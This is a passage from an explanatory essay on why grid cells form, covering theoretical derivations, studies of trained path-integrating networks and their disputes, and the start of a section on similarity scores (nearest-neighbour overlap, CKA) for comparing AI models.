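where the sum runs over all waves *k*, *Ĵ*(*k*) is the strength of wave *k* in the connections, and *r̂*(*k*) is its strength in the firing field of a single place cell. Since the total of |*Ĵ*(*k*)|² is fixed, the neuron does best to spend all of it on waves for which *r̂*(*k*) is largest. These waves share one frequency but can run in any direction. If negative connections are possible, any mixture of them does equally well in a large box, while the edges of a small box favour squares.

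A wave has troughs below zero. If connections can't be negative, the simplest way to raise the troughs is to add a constant. The constant uses up part of the fixed total without adding to the variance, so the best pattern has shallow troughs. Three waves at 60 degrees to one another produce such a pattern. Their sum reaches 3 where their crests coincide but never falls below −1.5, while the sum of two waves at right angles ranges from −2 to 2.

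The table compares the patterns when all their waves are equally strong. The score is Dordek and colleagues' measure of how much of a pattern is left for the preferred frequency, and would be 0.5 if nothing were wasted. *Overtones* are extra waves at multiples and combinations of the preferred frequencies, which can fill in troughs with less waste than a constant.

| Waves | Pattern | Highest and lowest sum | Score with a constant | Best score with overtones |
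|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Stripes | 1 and −1 | 0.167 | At most 0.25 |
| Two at 90° | Square lattice | 2 and −2 | 0.10 | At most 0.25 |
| Three at 60° | Triangular lattice | 3 and −1.5 | 0.20 | At least 0.2558 |

The triangular lattice's advantage is only about 2 per cent, but simulations that started from stripes, squares or random connections all converged on it.

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019), reach the same result by adding a small penalty for negative firing. When they expand the penalty as a power series, its cubic term affects only sets of three waves that satisfy

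*k*₁ + *k*₂ + *k*₃ = 0,

where each *k* is an arrow giving a wave's direction and frequency. Three arrows of equal length can add up to zero only if they form an equilateral triangle. The argument doesn't depend on firing rates being nonnegative as such. Most nonlinear responses that treat positive and negative activity differently have a cubic term and would also favour triangles.

Both derivations need a preferred frequency, which comes from the place cells. Ordinary bell-shaped firing fields do not provide one, because their *r̂*(*k*) is largest at a frequency of zero, and Dordek and colleagues got no triangular lattices from them. To get these lattices, they had to add a ring of suppressed firing around each field or otherwise make the input average zero. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (Schaeffer and colleagues, 2023) checked two critical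 assumptions of Sorscher and colleagues' theory against recordings of place cells and found that neither is likely to be true.

A preferred frequency can arise without such place cells. In *Self-Supervised Grid Cells Without Path Integration*, Pettersen and colleagues (2024) limited the network's capacity and required distances between activity patterns to match distances in space, but only over short ranges. This too produces triangular lattices, whose spacing depends on the range over which distances have to match.

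None of these models produces realistic modules unless it also has to track movement. Dorrell and Whittington point out that the cells form two groups whose axes differ by 30 degrees, a pattern that experimenters have not observed in animals. Shifted copies are an inefficient way to encode position. In the corridor's module of 5, each of the five cells responds the same way at positions 2, 7 and 12. Cells with different spacings or orientations would distinguish places better, because one cell could separate places where another responds identically. Real modules lack this variety, which is evidence that they do something besides encoding position.

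### What the movement constraint adds

Dorrell, Latham and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Neural Representations*, turned path integration into an equation. Let *g*(*x*) be the list of all neurons' firing rates when the animal is at position *x*. For each step *d* there must be a matrix *W*(*d*) such that

*g*(*x* + *d*) = *W*(*d*)*g*(*x*) for every position *x*.

The matrix for a step north must work at every position, so an animal that has gone north, east and south can infer that a step west leads home, even if it has never taken that step. In the corridor, *W*(1) moves each module on by one cell.

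This equation severely limits the possible codes. The simplest example is a pair of neurons that encode the animal's heading θ with activities cos *n*θ and sin *n*θ (ignoring for a moment that firing rates cannot be negative). When the animal turns by δ, the new activities are

cos *n*(θ + δ) = cos *n*δ cos *n*θ − sin *n*δ sin *n*θ,

sin *n*(θ + δ) = sin *n*δ cos *n*θ + cos *n*δ sin *n*θ.

The coefficients depend on the turn δ but not on the heading θ, as the equation requires. Each frequency *n* takes up two neurons, one for the sine and one for the cosine. Dorrell and colleagues use group theory to show that, apart from a constant, every code that satisfies the equation is a mixture of sines and cosines, and that *N* neurons can support fewer than *N*/2 frequencies.

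Modules follow from combining this limit with nonnegative firing. To keep its firing rate nonnegative efficiently, each neuron needs a preferred frequency and several overtones. The population cannot have a separate set of frequencies for each neuron, so neurons must share sets. Shifting a wave changes its phase but not its frequency, so shifted copies of one lattice all use the same set. Dorrell and colleagues present this step as a heuristic argument rather than a proof, and support it with numerical optimisation, which produced modules of shifted lattices. Adding path integration also aligns the grid cells' axes in other models.

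### What the nonlinear objective adds

The movement constraint explains why a module consists of shifted copies, but it doesn't explain why an animal has several modules. That depends on how one measures the quality of a code. Many models use a *linear* objective, which keeps rewarding the network for increasing the difference between two activity patterns, even if they are already easy to tell apart. Dorrell and colleagues instead minimise

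∬ exp(−‖*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x*′)‖² / 2σ²) χ(*x*, *x*′) *p*(*x*) *p*(*x*′) d*x* d*x*′.

The exponential measures how easily one could confuse the activity at *x* with the activity at *x*′. The factor χ is close to 0 for neighbouring positions and close to 1 for distant ones, so confusing two spots a millimetre apart is barely penalised. The function *p* gives more weight to places the animal visits often. A constraint also caps each neuron's average squared firing rate, because firing uses energy.

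Separating two identical activity patterns by a distance of σ reduces the exponential from 1 to 0.61. Moving them from 3σ to 4σ apart reduces it only from 0.011 to 0.0003. The code therefore improves most by separating places whose patterns are still similar. In the corridor, positions 2, 7 and 12 produce the same activity in the module of 5, and the module of 4 separates them. Modules whose spacings have simple ratios would fail to separate many of the same places, as the modules of 2, 4 and 6 do. The best codes thus have simple frequency ratios within a module, which keep firing nonnegative, but not between modules.

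This objective also produces triangular lattices without specially shaped place cells. Low frequencies vary too little within the area that the animal visits, while high frequencies separate nearby positions unnecessarily. The triangular lattice fits more frequencies into the useful band between these extremes than any other lattice does.

Dorrell and Whittington ran the optimisation with and without each requirement. When neurons are few and the code need not support path integration, the linear objective gives ordinary place cells and the nonlinear one gives cells with several randomly placed fields. Adding path integration, still with few neurons, gives a single grid module under the linear objective and several under the nonlinear one. If there are more neurons than positions to distinguish, the best code consists of place cells in every case.

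These results count against simply inferring that systems share a code because they share a world. A rat's hippocampus and entorhinal cortex encode position differently, even though they are in the same animal moving through the same room. In large spaces, many hippocampal cells have several irregular firing fields, much like the best code that does not have to support path integration.

A linear probe fitted to the corridor's 12 cells would account for only about 1.3 per cent of the variance in position, even though the cells determine position exactly. A linear probe could therefore miss a map in this form. If a linear probe recovers latitude from a language model, the model must encode at least some spatial information in a simpler form.

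### How well the derivation fits

Dorrell and colleagues' theory makes predictions beyond the facts it was designed to explain, including that neighbouring modules should be rotated relative to each other by 3 to 8 degrees. Many modules in existing recordings show small offsets, although Dorrell and colleagues call their comparison rudimentary.

The theory does worse in three dimensions. It predicts a regular lattice of firing fields, but recordings from rats and bats moving through three-dimensional spaces show irregularly arranged fields. Dorrell and colleagues suggest that animals' navigation in three dimensions may be suboptimal. That is plausible for rats, which spend most of their lives on surfaces, but less so for bats. This explanation also makes the theory harder to test if researchers count a good fit as evidence of optimality but attribute a bad fit to the animal's suboptimal navigation.

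The theory doesn't explain conjunctive cells, because the matrix *W*(*d*) replaces the network's whole set of connections at each step, so no neurons carry information about movement. When researchers train ordinary recurrent networks, which receive velocity as an input, the networks usually develop a single module and seem to path-integrate with stripe-like "band cells" instead. Dorrell and Whittington know of only one other model in which several modules emerge as the best solution, described in *Self-Supervised Learning of Representations for Space Generates Multi-Modular Grid Cells* (Schaeffer and colleagues, 2023). That model uses the same nonlinear objective, so its success is not fully independent support. No model that starts from the task yet reproduces all four facts.

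### Do animals use grid cells for path integration?

The derivation matters much more for neuroscience if animals use grid cells to path-integrate. Damage to the medial entorhinal cortex, where grid cells are found, impairs path integration, but it also affects many other kinds of cell. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) wrote in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* that there was little direct experimental evidence linking grid cells to path integration, because grid cells are hard to separate from their neighbours.

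Gill, Ancau and colleagues (2017) ran the most selective test, reported in *Impaired path integration in mice with disrupted grid cell firing*. They removed NMDA receptors, which respond to the neurotransmitter glutamate, from a region next to the hippocampus that includes the entorhinal cortex. This disrupted the firing of grid cells but not of other spatially selective cells in the entorhinal cortex and hippocampus, and the mice became worse at path integration. A general loss of spatial coding cannot easily explain this result, but the receptors serve other functions too, so removing them may have had effects that the recordings did not reveal.

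Other genetic evidence supports the same conclusion, but less precisely. According to the review *Spatial memory deficits in Alzheimer's disease*, mice that lack a type of AMPA receptor in the medial entorhinal cortex have trouble finding their way home when external cues are reduced. In *Disruption of the grid cell network in a mouse model of early Alzheimer's disease*, Ying and colleagues (2022) studied mice with a genetic form of Alzheimer's-like disease that disrupts grid cells. In complete darkness, affected adults were at their refuge when they first touched the wall 29 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for healthy adults. These percentages come from 9 and 8 mice respectively, whose neurons were not recorded, and the disease damages more than grid cells.

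Grid cells need information about movement. *Impaired speed encoding and grid cell periodicity* describes mice whose neurons encode running speed poorly and whose grid patterns have almost completely broken down. It also cites experiments in which inactivating a source of heading signals impaired the grid. But inactivating the hippocampus also impairs the grid, so grid cells don't depend on movement signals alone.

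Recordings made during path integration complicate this argument. In *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation*, Peng, Throm and colleagues (2025) trained mice to search an arena for a lever and then return home for food, and recorded 931 grid cells. The cells had clear lattices when the mice foraged freely, but no stable lattice during the homing task. Firing maps from two foraging sessions had a median correlation of 0.81, while the correlation between foraging maps and maps from homing trials in the dark was 0.01.

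Yet the cells kept their relations to one another. Pairs that tended to fire together during foraging also did so in the dark, with a correlation of 0.89 across 1,863 pairs. After the mouse reached the lever, the whole pattern shifted to line up with it. The direction of movement that the cells encoded also drifted, and this drift predicted which way the mouse would head home.

The movement constraint allows such a shift. If the code *g*(*x*) satisfies the equation, so does the shifted code *g*(*x* + *c*), because *g*(*x* + *c* + *d*) = *W*(*d*)*g*(*x* + *c*). The equation determines how activity changes when the animal moves, but not which activity corresponds to which location. A module can therefore keep the same internal geometry while its alignment with the room changes during a single journey.

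Shifts may also explain why, in an earlier study, darkness disrupted grid patterns in mice even when the cells that signal head direction remained largely accurate (Chen, Manson and colleagues, 2016, *Absence of Visual Input Results in the Disruption of Grid Cell Firing*). If a pattern slides across the floor as errors accumulate, its average over many minutes will look blurred even if the module works normally at each moment. Alternatively, self-motion may not be enough to sustain the grid in mice. Together, the experiments make it likely that animals use grid cells for path integration, but they do not support the idea of one fixed coordinate system for a whole environment.

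### A list of conditions

The mathematics supports a conditional form of convergence, in which systems that solve the same navigation problem under the same constraints should arrive at similar codes. Removing a constraint can change the best code completely. The table compares these constraints with those on a *transformer* (the type of network used in language models such as Llama-2) trained only to predict text.

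| Constraint | What it contributes | Does a text-trained transformer share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Movement as input, with one update rule per step that works everywhere | Shifted copies within a module | No. It receives pieces of text, and no piece changes the hidden state in the same way in every context. |
| Nonnegative firing | Lattices in single neurons | Not in the hidden state, whose entries can be positive or negative. |
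| An energy cost | Economical use of activity | Partly. Weight decay and normalisation limit the size of weights and activity, but training doesn't usually charge for activity itself. |
| Nonlinear decoding | Several modules | Yes. Later layers can respond to combinations of earlier activity. |
| Fewer neurons than positions | Grid cells instead of place cells | Unclear. The hidden state has thousands of dimensions but must use them for every topic. |

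Rotating a set of activity vectors preserves their geometry but mixes up the roles of individual units. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) shows why nonnegative firing and the need to save energy might also keep a brain from rotating its codes freely. Suppose two independent quantities each vary between −1 and 1. A neuron that follows one of them needs a baseline of 1 to keep its firing rate from going negative. A neuron that follows 0.8 times one minus 0.6 times the other varies just as much, but it needs a baseline of 1.4 and so uses more energy. The neurons therefore use the least energy when each follows one quantity.

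A transformer's hidden state is under no such pressure, so there is little reason to expect single units in it to fire on a triangular lattice, even if the model has a good map. A periodic pattern would not be enough to establish path integration either, since co-occurrence statistics alone can produce waves in word vectors. Some text does describe movement, such as the directions "go two blocks north, then turn left". Training on many such routes would favor learning consistent rules for updating position, but a model can predict most text without them.

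## Training networks to navigate and looking for grid cells

Theorists can derive which code is best under constraints they have chosen, or they can train a network on a task and see whether the solution it finds on its own contains grid cells. Premise 2 of the convergence argument would hold for navigation if path integration alone reliably produced grid cells, but most networks that learn the task do so without them, and some networks that have them seem to keep track of position with other units.

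The usual experiment uses a *recurrent network*, which feeds its activity at one step back into itself at the next and so can keep a running estimate of position. The network receives a simulated animal's velocity and has to output the animal's position. Researchers then plot each unit's average activity at every spot in the arena, as they would for a neuron, and give the plot a *grid score*. To calculate the score, they compute how well the plot matches shifted copies of itself, then rotate the resulting pattern and compare it with the unrotated version. A triangular lattice matches itself after a turn of 60 or 120 degrees but not after 30, 90 or 150, and the score measures this difference.

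### The first grid-like units

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained a network of only 100 units to compute an animal's *x* and *y* coordinates from its speed and direction. Training also penalised large input and output weights, and it penalised high activity as a stand-in for the energy that neurons use. Some units came to fire at locations that formed a lattice, although nothing in the input was periodic. Others fired in parallel stripes or along a wall, as some neurons in the entorhinal cortex do.

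The shape of the lattices depended on the shape of the arena. They were rectangular in a square box and closer to triangular in triangular and hexagonal ones, whereas real grid cells fire in a triangular lattice even in square boxes. Cueva and Wei pointed out that laboratory rats have usually been in other spaces, and suggested testing whether rats raised in a single square enclosure would develop square lattices. A simpler explanation is that the networks' units could have negative activity, which removes the main reason to expect a triangular lattice.

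The lattices also had few repeats. The network's output was a weighted sum of its units' activities, and if those units share one repeating lattice, the sum repeats too. A repeating sum cannot produce a coordinate that rises steadily from one wall to the other, so training on coordinates favours units that don't repeat.

In the same year, Andrea Banino and colleagues reported grid-like units in a larger network trained to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells with bell-shaped firing fields. The grid-like units were in a layer between the recurrent part and the output. Training applied *dropout* to this layer, randomly silencing half its units at each step. They concluded that a generic network trained to path-integrate develops grid-like representations.

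Sorscher and colleagues later found that these units had grid scores no higher than those of maps made by blurring random noise. Blurred noise has bumps of similar size at irregular distances, and in a large enough collection some maps will look roughly hexagonal by chance. When the simulated animal walked past the place where a wall of the training arena had been, the network's hidden units usually froze at the values they had at the boundary, whereas real grid cells continue their pattern.

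### Getting triangles reliably

Sorscher and colleagues obtained much better lattices from a simpler recurrent network. They set negative activity to zero and gave the target place cells a *centre-surround* shape, with a ring of suppressed activity around each firing field. Weight decay on the recurrent connections helped the network path-integrate beyond the walls of its training arena.

They then varied the targets and whether activity had to be nonnegative in three architectures: their own network, one like Banino's, and Dordek and colleagues' model. In all three, broad targets without a suppressed ring gave square lattices. Targets with the ring gave irregular patterns, and requiring activity to be nonnegative turned these into triangular lattices.

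This agreement across architectures looks like convergence, but Dordek and colleagues' model doesn't path-integrate. In all three models, a layer of units must be linked to place cells of a particular shape through a single layer of connections. Sorscher and colleagues acknowledge that one cannot infer the task of path integration from the existence of grid cells. Path integration aligns the axes of the lattices, but in these experiments it doesn't make them triangular.

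### Eleven thousand networks

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) tested how often networks trained to navigate develop grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks, varying the architecture, the units' response function, the training method, the targets and the random starting weights. They counted a network as successful if its error was below 10 centimetres in an arena 2.2 metres wide, and as possibly having grid cells if even one unit had a grid score above 0.8.

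Nearly 90 per cent of the networks learned the navigation task, but only about 10 per cent of those had a grid-like unit, according to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022). Even that 10 per cent overstates how common such units are, because the search concentrated on settings that had produced grid cells in earlier work. Whether grid-like units appeared depended almost entirely on what the network had to output.

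| Target | Grid-like lattices |
|---|---|
| *x* and *y* coordinates | None |
| Distance and angle | None |
| Place cells with bell-shaped fields | None |
| Difference of two bell curves | Rarely |
| Difference of softmaxes | Often, but sensitive to the width of the fields |
| Difference of softmaxes, with varied widths and several fields per cell | None |

A *softmax* turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. Here, each output unit has a preferred location *μ*, and its share when the animal is at *x* is

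exp(−‖*x* − *μ*‖²/2*σ*²)

divided by the sum of this expression over all output units. Subtracting a second softmax with a larger width *σ* leaves a peak with a suppressed ring around it.

The published papers described the training target as a narrow bell curve minus a wider one of equal height. Such a target has no peak above zero, because the difference is 1 − 1 = 0 at the centre and negative everywhere else, where the wider curve is higher. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the researchers' code instead used softmaxes, which divide each curve by its own total and so make the narrower one taller. When they trained networks on the targets as described in the papers, no grid cells appeared.

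They also tested Sorscher and colleagues' theory of these targets, which specifies which differences of bell curves have the preferred spatial frequency that a lattice needs. No lattices formed outside that range, as the theory predicts, but most networks inside it had grid scores no better than blurred noise. In the densest search inside the range, one run out of 1,086 did better than the networks trained on softmax differences, and two runs with the same settings but different random seeds did poorly. The theory therefore identifies a necessary but not sufficient condition for lattices in these networks.

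Almost every network that did form grid cells had only one module. The spacing of its lattice grew with the width of the target fields, which the experimenter sets, so a model of this kind cannot predict the spacing of an animal's grid cells.

The last row of the table is the strongest evidence against these models as accounts of the brain. Real place cells have fields of different widths, and many have several fields. Schaeffer and colleagues gave each target cell one field plus a random number of others, three on average, with widths from 6 centimetres to a metre. The networks located the animal as accurately as before, but their grid cells disappeared.

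A network can therefore learn the task without developing grid cells. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that path-integrating networks would probably never have led anyone to predict grid cells if experimenters hadn't already found them. Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist who was not involved, called reproducing a known result "postdiction" and considered it weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because networks have many adjustable parameters.

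Dorrell and Whittington reply that sensitivity to parameters does not refute the models, because the brain could use the parameters that work. They regard the unrealistic place cells as the more serious problem. Their first point is a fair defence of the models, but it doesn't help the convergence argument. If evolution had to find a narrow range of settings, that search, as well as the shared task, would explain why animals have grid cells. There would be no reason to expect an artificial network with the same task but different settings to develop grid cells too.

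### The reply and the rejoinder

Sorscher and colleagues published a response, which Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues quote and answer in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023). As quoted there, Sorscher and colleagues said the 2022 paper suggested that earlier work involved "non-transparent fine-tuning". They argued that the unified theory already accounted for the new results, that bell-shaped targets can produce lattices with suitable settings, and that lattices from softmax differences tolerate changes in field width.

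Schaeffer and colleagues found that the new code that came with the second claim used a more elaborate network, similar to Banino's, with 50 per cent dropout, and that its lattices were square. When they reduced the dropout, or changed the learning rate or the training method, the lattices disappeared, but path integration remained good. They then returned to the original, simpler network and tried bell-shaped targets with widths from 5 to 50 centimetres. None gave grid scores that stood out from those of blurred noise.

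On the third claim, the response had shown results for widths between 11 and 13 centimetres, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues had originally tested 8 to 20 centimetres. They repeated their test with 4,096 units instead of 1,024, to match the response, and again found that lattices disappeared at some widths. They also trained nonnegative networks 20 times longer than Sorscher and colleagues had. These networks contained both triangular and square lattices, although the theory says that nonnegative activity should favour triangles.

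Part of this dispute is about presentation. The 2023 paper by Sorscher and colleagues names centre-surround targets as one of its two added constraints, but its highlights mention only path integration and nonnegative activity. Someone who read only the highlights would overestimate how much the task achieves by itself. The two groups agree more than their tone suggests, since both find that grid cells depend on the targets. They disagree about how wide a range of targets produces grid cells, and the rejoinder has better evidence on this because it tests more settings.

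### What several modules required

Schaeffer and colleagues left open the possibility that trained networks could explain grid cells. Their 2022 paper listed properties that might together be enough to produce grid cells, including nonnegative activity, a very large number of distinguishable positions and resistance to errors. In 2023, they trained a network without place-cell targets, and it formed several grid-cell modules with aligned axes.

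Dorrell and Whittington describe what went into it. The animal's velocity selects the network's whole matrix of recurrent weights, as in Dorrell and colleagues' movement constraint. Activity cannot be negative, and every activity pattern has the same length. Three further terms enter the *loss*, the quantity that training minimises:

- a separation term pushes apart the activity patterns for different places;
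- a capacity term limits the overall activity, so that the network has to use a small range of patterns well;
- a *conformal isometry* term requires short steps of equal length to change the activity by equal amounts, wherever the animal is and whichever way it moves.

Dorrell and Whittington see this as strong support for the view that grid cells are an efficient code for path integration. The evidence is better than the evidence from earlier networks because these terms describe generally desirable properties of a spatial code and don't set the grid spacing through the shape of a place cell. But the researchers who chose this combination of terms already knew what they wanted to explain.

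In some related models, grid-like patterns depend largely on the conformal isometry term in the loss. In *Conformal Isometry of Lie Group Representation in Recurrent Network of Grid Cells* (2022), Dehong Xu and colleagues removed parts of the loss one at a time. Grid-like patterns did not emerge without the conformal isometry term. When they instead removed a term covering steps of zero length, hexagonal patterns still emerged, but the network could not path-integrate accurately. *Hexagons all the way down* reports that 100 per cent of cells were grid-like in a model that used the conformal constraint, and describes the connection between path integration and grid cells in the early trained networks as weak.

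Conversely, the network in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* path-integrates but has no grid cells. Path integration and grid cells can therefore each occur without the other, at least in artificial networks.

### Grid cells from predicting observations

An animal can compare what it expected to sense with what it senses, but it does not receive its coordinates or the correct place cell activity as a training signal. Several recent models are therefore trained to predict sensory input instead of spatial targets.

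*Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025) argues that a self-prediction objective forces a network to develop grid-like codes, because the network must keep its measure of distance consistent as it moves. The network starts from the activity of simulated spatial cells and receives a sequence of movements, so it still depends on a spatial code the researchers supplied.

Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026) removed that dependence in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*. Their network has 2,048 units. At each step, half of them receive a noisy, partly masked sensory observation, the animal's speed, and how far it has turned. The network must predict the complete next observation. It also obeys *Dale's law*, a pattern generally observed in real neurons, in which each cell either excites all the cells it connects to or inhibits all of them.

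After training, the network had 307 place-like units and 58 grid-like ones. Most of the grid-like units received no external input. Place cells appeared earlier in training than grid cells, as they do in young rodents. When the researchers moved the trained network into a maze of narrow corridors and continued training, the grid cells' lattices broke into fragments, but re-formed in the open arena. Experimenters had seen the same fragmentation in rats.

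Wang and colleagues attribute the two cell types to two parts of the prediction problem. To fill in masked entries, the network must restore a corrupted observation to one that could occur at that place, which favours units tied to single locations. To predict the next observation, it must also update its estimate as the animal moves, which favours a code that changes in the same way everywhere.

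The place cells are much more robust than the grid cells. Over ten random seeds, the network formed an average of 299 place-like units (standard deviation 5) but only 30 grid-like units (standard deviation 19). These counts use a grid-score threshold of 0.3, much lower than the 0.8 in Schaeffer and colleagues' search. In a sweep over 1,000 combinations of settings, which used an even lower threshold of 0.1, place cells formed under nearly all conditions, but grid-like patterns failed to form when most of the input was masked.

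Removing Dale's law had a larger effect, reducing the number of grid-like units from 58 to 3. When each unit could learn its own *bias*, a constant added to its input, none remained. Wang and colleagues suggest that units with a bias can keep their activity low without inhibition from other units. Removing the movement signals did not eliminate the grid cells, presumably because the network could infer movement from changes in its observations. Like most earlier models, this one formed only one module.

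This is the best evidence so far that a network can develop grid cells without spatial targets. It also adds to the evidence that the wiring matters as much as the task, since networks with the same data and objective gained or lost the grid code depending on rules about signs and biases. Wang and colleagues compare their objective to next-token prediction in language models. The comparison is limited because they generated observations that are similar at neighbouring places and change smoothly along a path, while the words of a text have no such regular relation to positions in space.

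### A transformer with a learned position code

Transformers can also develop these cells if researchers change how the models represent position. A transformer compares all the items in a sequence at once, so it needs a *position encoding* to mark each item's position. In an ordinary language model, this is the token's place in the text, which increases by one with each token, whatever the text is about.

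*Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation* (2021) replaces this counter with a recurrent position encoding, which the network computes from the previous encoding. The encoding can then follow a walker's movements through an environment, so two observations made in the same spot receive similar encodings even if they are many steps apart. The model reproduces the tuning of place cells and grid cells.

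This finding shows that the transformer architecture doesn't prevent a brain-like spatial code from forming. But the change gives the model a component suited to path integration, so the finding doesn't show that a transformer will develop such a code from text. Dorrell and Whittington also note that researchers in this line of work divided the network into modules in advance, so the model explains the lattices better than it explains the modules.

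### Path integration without the grid cells

Even when a trained network has grid cells, it may not use them to track position. Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023), in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, trained Sorscher and colleagues' network in three environments and then disabled units to see which ones it needed. The joint activity of 604 of its 4,096 units traced out a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Most of these units were band cells, which fire in stripes. Only 56 were also among the 604 units with the highest grid scores, fewer than the roughly 89 expected by chance.

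Disabling high-scoring grid cells harmed path integration about as much as disabling units at random, while disabling band-like units harmed it much more. Disabling 200 band-like units broke up the torus and left the network with almost no ability to path-integrate.

Band cells, which fire in stripes, can together track an animal's movement in two dimensions. Suppose one group has stripes 40 centimetres apart and tracks movement east, while a second group with the same spacing tracks movement in a direction 60 degrees north of east. If the animal moves 10 centimetres east, the first group's activity advances by 10/40, or a quarter of a cycle. The animal has moved only 10 × cos 60° = 5 centimetres in the second group's direction, so that group advances by an eighth of a cycle. Each group tracks movement along one direction, and its activity goes round a ring as the animal moves. The positions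 on the two rings together define a point on a torus.

A third group at 120 degrees would move back by an eighth of a cycle, which is the second group's advance minus the first's. This group adds no new information, but a unit that sums all three waves will fire on a triangular lattice. So grid cells can be a product of the path integrator rather than the integrator itself. *Unfolding the Black Box of Recurrent Neural Networks for Path Integration* reports a similar flow of information, found by cutting connections between groups of units in a trained network. Velocity signals go first to the band cells, which integrate them together with the grid cells, and the grid cells output the location. This gives grid cells a larger role than Schøyen and colleagues' results do.

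Sorscher and colleagues got a conflicting result in their own network. Disabling the units with the highest grid scores made path integration significantly worse, while disabling those with the lowest scores had comparatively little effect. Band cells were probably among the low-scoring units, since stripes lack sixfold symmetry. The two studies trained their networks in different numbers of environments and used different comparisons, but neither difference obviously explains the conflict. Trained networks may differ in how much they rely on their grid cells.

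The network trained by Sorscher and colleagues works like a hand-designed attractor network when all its units are considered together, but not at the level of individual connections. In a hand-designed network, distinct groups of neurons push the activity in different directions. Sorscher and colleagues found no such groups in their trained network, but when they added up the effects of all the units, a velocity signal did push the activity pattern in the right direction.

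The brain, with its conjunctive cells, seems to use something closer to the hand-designed arrangement. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that the brain and standard trained networks appear to path-integrate by fundamentally different mechanisms. Recordings from animals also link grid cells to path integration, as in the homing experiment by Peng and colleagues. Clark and Nolan found that mice did better on trials that required path integration when their grid cells' firing was anchored to the task environment (*Task-anchored grid cell firing is selectively associated with successful path integration-dependent behaviour*, 2024). Neither result rules out that other cells do the integrating and grid cells reflect their output.

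Band cells might contribute in animals as well. Cueva and Wei cite recordings of band-like cells in the rodent entorhinal cortex, though the stripes were less clear than those in their network. Schøyen and colleagues propose disabling specific cell types in animals and then testing path integration, which would address the question directly. Until someone does this, a triangular lattice in an artificial unit is evidence that the network and the brain encode position similarly, but not that they compute it the same way.

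### Predicting recordings without grid cells

Researchers also test how well these networks predict the activity maps of recorded neurons, by fitting a weighted sum of the network units' maps to each neuron's map. Nayebi and colleagues (2021) found that path-integrating networks predicted neurons in the entorhinal cortex of mice almost as well as neurons from other mice did. This is surprising if the networks have few realistic grid cells and only one module.

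As a control, Sorscher and colleagues generated random maps that matched recordings of 778 rat neurons only in their means and in how activity at different places was correlated. These maps predicted the neurons essentially as well as another animal's neurons did, while perfect, hand-made grid cells did worse. Most entorhinal neurons are not clean grid cells, so a varied collection of maps fits them better than a regular one.

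Schaeffer and colleagues propose that what counts is the number of independent patterns a network offers. They measured it with the *participation ratio*,

(Σ *λ*ᵢ)² / Σ *λ*ᵢ²,

where each *λ*ᵢ is the variance of the network's activity along one of its principal directions. Ten equal variances give a ratio of 10, and if one variance is much larger than the rest, the ratio is close to 1. Across the architectures they tested, networks with a higher ratio had higher published prediction scores. They caution that this correlation is not yet strong evidence, but two other groups found the same relationship for vision in macaques and hearing in humans. A network may thus predict recordings well because a weighted sum can combine its many patterns into almost any map, including maps that none of its units resembles.

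## Measuring similarity between AI models

Misleading similarity scores also affect comparisons between AI models, which supply most of the evidence for the Platonic representation hypothesis. In 2026 several groups re-examined that evidence, often using the same models and images as Huh and colleagues. They broadly agree that better language models match vision models more closely in how they roughly group items, at least among the models in the original study. They disagree about how detailed the match is and whether it extends to the whole arrangement of items.

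### Two similarity scores

The *mutual nearest-neighbour score* is the average share of an item's *k* closest neighbours that two models have in common. If *N*_A(*i*) is the set of the *k* items closest to item *i* in model A, *N*_B(*i*) is the same for model B, and there are *n* items, the score is

(1/*n*) Σ |*N*_A(*i*) ∩ *N*_B(*i*)| / *k*.

Suppose two models each place five animals on a line. A vision model puts the robin at 0, the sparrow at 1, the bat at 3, the mouse at 7 and the rat at 8, so the bat is closest to the birds. A language model puts the sparrow at 0, the robin at 1, the rat at 4, the mouse at 5 and the bat at 6.5, so the bat is closest to the rodents. With *k* = 2, each animal's two nearest neighbours are as follows.

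| Animal | Vision model | Language model | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | Sparrow, bat | Sparrow, rat | 0.5 |
| Sparrow | Robin, bat | Robin, rat | 0.5 |
| Bat | Sparrow, robin | Mouse, rat | 0 |
| Mouse | Rat, bat | Rat, bat | 1 |
| Rat | Mouse, bat | Mouse, bat | 1 |

The score is the average of the last column, 0.6. This is only slightly above the 2/4 = 0.5 that two unrelated models would score on average, since each animal has only four possible neighbours. With *k* = 1, the models agree about every animal except the bat and score 0.8, compared with 0.25 by chance. With *k* = 4, any two models score 1, because every animal's neighbours are all the others. A neighbour score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing both *k* and the number of items.

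*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) compares the whole table of similarities. Let *K*ᵢⱼ be the inner product of model A's vectors for items *i* and *j*, and *L*ᵢⱼ the same for model B. Shift each table so that every row and column averages zero, and call the results *K̄* and *L̄*. Then

CKA = Σ *K̄*ᵢⱼ*L̄*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K̄*ᵢⱼ² · Σ *L̄*ᵢⱼ²),

where the sums run over all pairs of items. CKA is 1 if the two geometries are the same apart from overall scale. For the five animals it is 0.37, while shuffling the animals in one model gives 0.25 on average.

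CKA can change when the neighbour score does not. If the vision model placed the mouse and the rat at 70 and 71 instead of 7 and 8, every animal would keep the same two neighbours, so the neighbour score would stay at 0.6, but CKA would fall to 0.18.

### The 2024 measurements

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with one another on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that solved more of 19 image-classification tasks also had more similar neighbours for the photographs.

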